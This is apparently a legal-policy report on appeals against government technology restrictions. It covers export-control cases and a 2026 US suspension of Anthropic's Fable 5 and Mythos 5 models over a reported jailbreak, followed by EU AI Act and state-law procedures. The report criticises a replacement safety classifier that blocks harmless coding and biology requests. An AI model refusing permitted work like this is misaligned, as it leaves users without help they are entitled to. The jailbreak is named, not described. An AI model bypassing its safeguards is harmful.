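A government that expects to lose can also end the case by lifting the restriction. US Ordnance, an American arms manufacturer, sued after the State Department adopted a policy of refusing its export licences, which fall under a separate arms-export law. The company lost in the district court and appealed. On 6 April 2007 the department wrote that it would end the policy within two weeks. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide (*United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State*, 2007).

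Courts sometimes continue with a case if the government seems likely to repeat what it did, but these judges saw no reasonable prospect of that. They also vacated the lower court's ruling, so it no longer had legal force. US Ordnance got its applications processed again, which most companies would probably accept. But the judges left open whether the APA applies to refusals of arms-export licences, so the next company in the same position has no precedent to cite. A restriction that lasts five weeks, like the one on Synopsys, is also likely to end before a court can rule on it.

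### The case for narrow review

When Congress created the exemption in 1949, it reasoned that export control was a temporary extension of wartime measures and was closely tied to foreign policy and national security. Export control is no longer temporary, but the second reason still applies. If a court suspended a refusal, chips might leave the country and be impossible to recover. If a refusal rests on classified evidence, the regulations let the government show it to the judge alone, which protects the source but prevents the company from answering the evidence.

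Foreign policy is the hardest of these matters for a judge to assess. The US government may delay a licence to gain leverage in trade talks, or refuse one to persuade an ally to adopt the same control. A judge can check facts, such as whether the buyer is really a university, but has no good way to decide how much a concession from China is worth.

*Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, urged Congress to repeal the exemption of export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). ACUS argued that much of the Commerce Department's licensing work resembles that of other agencies, and that the APA already makes allowance for military and foreign affairs. It said judges could check the facts and the law while leaving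 policy to officials. It also proposed sending all cases to one specialised appeals court and giving a company's lawyers access to secret evidence under a protective order where security permitted. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the export control law in 2018.

ACUS has the better argument for routine sales where the dispute is over what the buyer does. Its argument is weaker for urgent restrictions on a new technology, where the facts, the policy and the secret evidence may be hard to separate.

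### Bernstein and the encryption code

Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, brought the best-known constitutional challenge to export controls. He had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with the short program's source code, the version that people write and read. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. The department classified Snuffle as a munition, so he needed permission to post the code online, where foreigners could read it.

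Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing mainly that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official approval before they speak. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards, because an official can suppress speech before anyone has heard it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, the Supreme Court required three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must be the one to go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.

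A district judge ruled for Bernstein in 1996, holding that source code is speech. The government then moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Bernstein challenged those rules too and won again in 1997. The government appealed, arguing that it was controlling what the code could do, since anyone could use it on a computer to encrypt messages, and had no interest in suppressing Bernstein's ideas.

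On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code did not lose its protection as speech because it could also run a machine. The majority also found it odd that people could freely export the code in a printed book but needed a licence to export it on a disk. The dissenting judge saw source code as mainly a tool and exporting it as conduct.

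After finding that the rules restrained speech, the majority concluded that they lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials had almost unlimited discretion over encryption licences. The 90-day limit meant little because officials could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. The internal appeal had no firm deadline either, and an applicant who lost could not get ordinary judicial review. All three procedural gaps remain in the licensing system today.

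In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew its ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, allowing people to post publicly available source code after notifying officials. The court then sent the case back without a new decision. Bernstein challenged parts of the revised rules, but the district judge dismissed his case in 2003 because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement.

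Other courts have disagreed about source code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar challenge involving encryption code on a disk. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court in Ohio held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back because the rules had changed, without deciding whether the controls were constitutional.

### Does Bernstein protect model weights?

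Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training. A company that wanted to publish its weights abroad could use Bernstein's argument, but it could not cite the 1999 opinion as binding law. The majority also did not treat all software as expression, and it expressly left open the status of object code, the machine-readable version of a program. Weights look more like object code, since almost nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks.

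A scientist who releases weights so that others can check an experiment would have a stronger constitutional claim than a company that sells access to a secret model, and a claim involving a paper or readable training code would be stronger still. Much openly published software is already outside the export regulations, which reduces the need for a constitutional argument. The category that the AI Diffusion Rule created for the weights of advanced closed models disappears with that rule.

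Even if a court treated weights as speech and followed reasoning like that in *Bernstein*, the government might be able to keep a licence requirement if it added clear standards, a short deadline for decisions and prompt access to a judge. Courts have also tolerated prior restraints when they feared a catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

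## What happened when the US restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that evening. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product, as opposed to hardware, off the market. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, before any court had ruled on it.

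### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that took a voluntary approach to the same kind of risk. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could share their most capable models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough cyber capabilities to be covered. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders objected.

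Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government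 crackdown* adds, citing Axios, that at least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning. The government spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before the "export, re-export, or transfer" of either model to any destination or any "foreign person", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Foreign persons included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's own staff. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off access for all users.

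The shutdown therefore cut off American customers, whom the letter did not cover, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time. R Street argues that Anthropic had no alternative, because users can disguise their location and a foreign engineer may work in the company's own office. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

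Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The formal controls on Mythos 5 had ended, but Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other Glasswing partners could have it.

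### Two accounts of the risk

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account that weekend. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and the administration then acted reluctantly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

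Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global, when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

Anthropic disputed the danger and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown. It said the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said the software flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that no frontier developer could release anything new if governments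 withdrew models over findings like this. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government because Kessler had cited CAISI's role in assessing risk, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.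 Officials could also accept that the safeguards are strong and still think the remaining risk is too high.

The government's stronger argument is about what the next jailbreak might do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from reaching those abilities. An official who heard on Thursday that someone had bypassed some of the safeguards could not be sure by Friday that nobody would bypass the rest. The other models in Anthropic's comparison might match Fable 5 on the reported flaws without having Mythos 5's abilities behind their safeguards.

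In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive for a similar reason. If a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This reasoning justifies the first few days of the suspension better than the last few, because by then Anthropic and the government had been examining the evidence together for two weeks.

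The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. Both accounts could be true if officials made the request without showing Anthropic enough evidence to persuade it.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department can require an export licence only for an export or a similar transfer. When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. If a Canadian visitor asks the question in Chicago, nothing has to leave the country, and the deemed-export rule treats the exchange as an export only if Anthropic has released "technology" or source code to the visitor.

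The Harvard Law Review published an essay arguing that ordinary use of a model is not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, according to the essay, even though a determined expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

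Commerce's strongest argument concerns the models' answers, which Anthropic does release to users. The regulations' definition of technology includes information necessary for the development or use of controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. Anthropic cannot know in advance every prompt that would produce such an answer, so Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution against prompts that the filters miss.

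Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' capabilities this way. Commerce could argue that enough access therefore amounts to a slow transfer of the model. But the same argument would apply to object code, which the rule excludes even though experts can reverse-engineer it.

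The argument about answers is more convincing, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. He restricted the models entirely and didn't specify any category of answers or any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Most answers, such as a summary of a lease, wouldn't help anyone build a controlled item. He also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

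Commerce had a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights is probably a release. Rozenshtein warned that excluding those engineers might keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June resolved this concern for Mythos 5 by exempting them.

R Street objects instead that the June letter amounted to the compulsory approval system that Trump's executive order had ruled out. This is a fair criticism of the policy, but it would be a weak argument in court. The order provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. It leaves agencies' other legal powers intact and creates no rights that a company could enforce.

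### Negotiation, a lawsuit and questions from Congress

Anthropic chose to negotiate with the government. This got Mythos 5 back to some users in two weeks and Fable 5 back to the public in less than three, faster than the 90 days BIS has to process an ordinary licence application. Anthropic had unusual bargaining power, because a long ban on a leading American model could have reduced confidence in the whole US industry. The settlement did not establish whether the letter was lawful or the government had judged the risk correctly.

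A customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court instead. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada, so the letter covered them directly. On 23 June the company filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would give it relief while the case was pending. It argued that a final judgment would come too late, because competitors would move ahead during the suspension and Legion could not catch up.

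Legion claimed that the order went beyond three laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). All three claims faced difficulties:

- Courts rarely find that an agency has exceeded powers like those in the Export Control Reform Act.
- Most export-control decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law, protects the exchange of "informational materials", which Legion argued included the models. Commerce, however, had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such protection.

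The court might also have had to decide whether a customer had standing to challenge a letter addressed to its supplier. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the court decided none of these questions and, as in the US Ordnance case, set no precedent. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

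Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had written to Lutnick on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They wanted to know what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what the department would require before lifting the restriction, and who would decide.

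One question was whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public-notice process in the Export Control Reform Act's section on emerging technologies. Kessler testified in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but Lutnick had also cited that section of the Act, and Kessler's answer does not settle whether using it required public notice.

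At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of a developer that bypassed the process in the June executive order, and that the industry now knew this. After that answer, a developer might reasonably doubt that the process is voluntary.

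### More false alarms in ordinary coding

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. It promised to work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic presented all this as its own commitments, some of which continued earlier work, so it is unclear how much Commerce demanded. In the letter of 26 June, however, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

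Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When that happens, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. MeriTalk described this as a temporary measure while Anthropic refined the safeguards. Even before the shutdown, the company had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

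*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining about tighter limits on coding and blocked questions about basic biology. The biology complaints may have had another cause, since the new classifier was for cybersecurity. Anthropic published no false-positive rate alongside its 99 percent figure. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of requests, a programmer who sent 200 a day would get two answers a day from the weaker model. At 10 percent, the programmer would get 20. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous, users gained little safety in return for these disruptions.

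### From July to December

No similar letter about another company's model seems to have become public by December 2026, but such letters are private, so there may have been others. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default". An informal request may be even harder for a company to appeal than a letter, because there is no legal order for a court to examine.

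The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November covers rented chips, not prompts. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. The firm doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, since the Remote Access Security Act has not become law.

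BIS has therefore moved closer to treating remote access as something it can control, which slightly helps the argument behind the June letter. The rule also gives BIS another power to send is-informed letters about specified items. However, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule removed the separate control on model weights. The rule leaves open whether answering a prompt is a release.

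Anthropic won a ruling in another dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), a federal court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process. R Street had already described Commerce's June letter as selective treatment of a disfavoured firm. The ruling makes that suspicion more reasonable, but it did not concern the letter, and the warnings from Amazon and other companies suggest that officials had some genuine reason for concern.

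### How far one case goes

The episode shows that the US government can get an AI model withdrawn worldwide within about a day of learning of a possible fault, without a hearing or the agreement of other departments. It does not show how often officials would be wrong to do so, or whether negotiation would work as quickly for a smaller developer or one whose model the government did not need.

Even in this case, nobody knows whether someone would have used Fable 5 for a serious attack during those eighteen days. Its record since July can't show this, because Anthropic changed the safeguards before bringing it back. The best available evidence would be the government's evaluation, particularly whatever officials had in writing when Lutnick sent the letter.

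## Who hears developers' complaints under EU and US state AI law?

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act against providers, the companies that supply general-purpose AI models. A provider that disagrees with a Commission decision can demand written reasons and challenge the decision in court, neither of which is assured under US export control. The Commission usually hears a provider's objection first, even when the objection is to its own decision. In the United States, state courts could hear a developer's complaint, but the main state laws on frontier AI require companies to publish and report information, so developers seldom face a refusal they could appeal.

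### Arguing against the systemic-risk label

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

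The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which arguments can succeed. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The jailbreak of Fable 5 supports that view, since a model keeps its abilities when someone bypasses its filters.

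Some developers have nothing to contest because these rules do not apply to them. In the guidelines' example, a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model if it can only do that narrow task. The weather group's run would use about 1/25 of that compute, so it would also fall outside the rules.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. Each time the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

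That right covers only models the Commission has designated in this way. A provider that reported its own model and had its arguments rejected has no equivalent right. Its case may improve with time, because the model is compared with the most advanced models and may fall well behind them within a year. The provider can send new evidence, and EU courts accept that substantial new facts may justify reopening a final decision, but the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to respond.

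Systemic risk is a vague concept. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns it into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The Commission can adapt such a category to new dangers, but providers struggle to know what they must disprove.

### A model just over the threshold

Suppose a French company sets the budget for a training run on 1 February 2027 and estimates that the run will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It wants to avoid the label.

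| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission and argue against the label | Provider | 15 February, two weeks after the estimate |
| Assess the arguments | Commission | None in Article 52 |
| Send a draft rejection and give access to the file | Commission | None in Article 52 |
| Reply to the draft | Provider | The Commission sets a date |
| Issue a final decision with reasons | Commission | None in Article 52 |
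| Ask the General Court to annul a rejection | Provider | Two months and ten days after receiving it |

The company's best argument is probably that its model is far from the frontier. If the most advanced models of 2027 took 10^27 FLOP, the company's training run would use about 1 percent as much. Under the guidelines, the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The company would still need evidence about its model's capabilities, because a better training method could make a relatively small model very capable.

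A company that contests the label must still meet the label's extra duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the duties end when the Commission informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The missing deadline is a weakness, but the EU's general treaty rules let the company formally call on the Commission to act and, if it gets no answer within two months, sue for failure to act. The lawsuit can make the Commission decide, but not necessarily in the company's favour.

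If the Commission rejects the arguments on 1 June, the company has until 11 August to sue. *Recital 169*, a page in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act, confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act. Companies sue first in the General Court, which is part of that institution, and can appeal on points of law. The judges can annul the rejection, but the Commission then decides again. The judges usually accept the Commission's complex technical judgements unless it has made an obvious mistake, so their review is closer to one of legality than of merits.

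ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lost a similar case in July 2024. The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that platforms above a certain size are "gatekeepers", and ByteDance argued that it was an exception. The General Court decided the case in eight months on a fast track, holding that the company's arguments did not clearly undermine the presumption. The AI guidelines set much the same standard.

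Interim relief is possible but uncertain. In September 2023 a judge excused Amazon from publishing a database of its advertisements while it contested its designation under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. A more senior judge reversed that order six months later. An AI provider would probably also struggle to show that writing risk assessments for a year would cause it irreparable harm.

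Raising the threshold would help many providers at once. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who warns of catastrophic risks, also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Without an update, each provider would have to argue its own case.

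### Fines and urgent bans

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

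Article 101 of the EU AI Act limits fines to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30 percent of a year's revenue, although the European Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate.

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The draft allowed only 14 days, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows.

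The provider can also see the documents behind the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted versions if they promise not to share them with the provider. This is similar to the protective orders that ACUS recommended for US export cases. The Commission does not disclose its internal papers, and in exceptional cases it can withhold other documents too.

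The provider can then challenge the fine in court, where judges conduct something close to a full merits review. They can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a weak appeal could lead to a larger one.

A ban can take effect much faster than a fine, because the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The 21-day period for a reply does not apply at this stage.

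Article 94 gives model providers some protection by extending to them the rights that companies have under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. In an emergency the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

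So the Commission could in principle remove a model from the European market about as quickly as the Commerce Department removed Fable 5. But the Commission would need initial evidence of a breach, while Commerce acted on a finding of risk. A provider that had followed every rule would have a good argument against an EU ban, even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

### Complaints that a provider did too little

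Other people can complain under the AI Act, mostly to allege that a company has broken it. Article 85 lets any person or organisation report a suspected violation to a national market surveillance authority. Article 89 lets downstream providers, which build their own products on someone else's model, complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, the July 2026 regulation requires it to hear the complainant before closing the case.

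A downstream company has no right to complain under Article 89 that a restriction should be lifted. Suppose the Commission banned a model and a small legal-software company lost the product it depended on, as Legion LegalTech did in California. The company could complain under Article 89 that the model's provider had broken the Act, but not that the ban was excessive. To challenge the ban in court, it would have to show that the decision affected it directly and individually, a test that EU judges interpret strictly. The provider could sue, but might prefer to negotiate.

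One reason for this imbalance is that a provider knows when it faces a restriction and can usually pay for lawyers, while people harmed by an unsafe model may not know which company made it. Complaints from the people harmed also help a small regulator decide where to look. But the Commission will tend to hear more about rules it has failed to enforce than about legitimate work it has stopped. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents while civil-society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

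### Relief before a dispute

Regulatory sandboxes let a company test an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Article 57 of the AI Act requires EU countries to provide them, alone or jointly. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority explains what the law requires. At the end, the company receives a report it can use to help show compliance. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the AI Act during the test. It remains liable for any damage it causes, and the authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

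A sandbox could prevent some over-restriction, because a company can settle a doubtful question before it spends money on a launch. Smaller firms generally take part for free. However, a sandbox is voluntary supervision, not an appeal. National authorities run most sandboxes, and they cannot remove the systemic-risk label from a model because only the Commission can do that.

The 2026 amendments offer another kind of early relief for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, the Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where another EU law protects people equally well. Manufacturers can ask for such limits during consultations, but no individual company has a right to have its request granted.

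### A right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act requires the government to show that a restriction on lawful computing is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a stricter test than proportionality. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* says the Act filled a gap in AI legislation.

An early draft of the Act allowed restrictions only for public health or safety. The Montana Legislature dropped that limit, so the state can also rely on other compelling interests. Examples of these interests in the Act's definitions include action against fraud and harmful deepfakes.

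The wording leaves unclear when the test applies. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) refers to restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this to mean that every restriction on lawful computing infringes those rights, or it could require a developer to prove an infringement first, which would be easier for someone publishing a model than for someone training one privately. The Act's introductory findings favour the broader reading, because the legislature applied the test there to "any restrictions". The word "citizens" could also be a problem for a company based in another state.

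There is no well-known court ruling under the Act, so the best guide to its meaning is probably strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Governments often lose under that test because they must show that no milder rule would work. A developer could ask a Montana court to declare a local restriction invalid. But because the Act is an ordinary statute, a future legislature could override it with a new AI law.

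Similar laws have been proposed more widely than they have been enacted. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative legislators and businesses, has published a model bill, and Ohio legislators introduced a version of it in 2025.

### Frontier-AI laws in three states

California's frontier-AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They do not need permission to train or release a model.

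California's law has no special appeal procedure because state officials do not issue licences, so developers have no refusals to appeal. The state's attorney general can sue a developer he thinks has broken the law for up to $1 million per violation. The developer can then defend itself before a judge, who decides whether it has to pay. In the EU, the Commission imposes the fine itself, and the provider has to go to court to overturn it.

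New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and also relies on lawsuits by the attorney general to enforce them. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A developer that thought one of the office's decisions was unlawful could probably challenge it through an Article 78 proceeding, New York's general procedure for challenging state agencies. The developer would normally have four months to file, and the court would decide whether the decision was lawful and rational, not whether the judge agreed with it.

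Illinois courts review an agency's decision under the state's Administrative Review Law only if the statute that gives the agency its power adopts that procedure. If a frontier-AI law does not adopt it, or does not mention appeals at all, a developer can usually still ask a court for a writ of certiorari, an older procedure in which a judge checks the agency's record.

A developer can also challenge any of these laws as a whole. It might argue that compulsory safety reports violate its right to free speech, or that a state is regulating business outside its borders. It could bring the challenge before being penalized if it could show a credible threat of enforcement.

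### The federal task force

Developers that object to a state AI law may get support from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force, and Attorney General Pam Bondi did so on 9 January 2026. According to her memo, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026), the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. At least 38 states had AI laws by then.

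Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department reviews state laws and refers to the task force those it considers too burdensome. Developers can complain informally by lobbying Commerce to refer a law, but officials have no duty to answer, and the task force would still have to persuade a court to suspend the law.

The Justice Department may find it difficult to overturn state AI laws. Its memo gave three possible grounds, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*: a state law may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or be unlawful for some other reason. The first ground became harder to win on in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork despite its large effects on farmers in other states. The second requires a federal rule that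 conflicts with the state law. Congress has overridden state rules on airline prices and routes, but the president cannot do the same for AI by executive order alone.

The task force's record in court is less clear than its mandate. The Justice Department appears to have joined one case, which Elon Musk's company xAI brought in April 2026 against a Colorado law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in areas such as jobs and loans. Colorado had repealed the law by July, though a federal proposal that month still singled it out, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The case does not seem to have produced a final ruling on whether the law was valid. Industry had opposed the law since 2024, so its repeal is weak evidence of what the federal challenge achieved.

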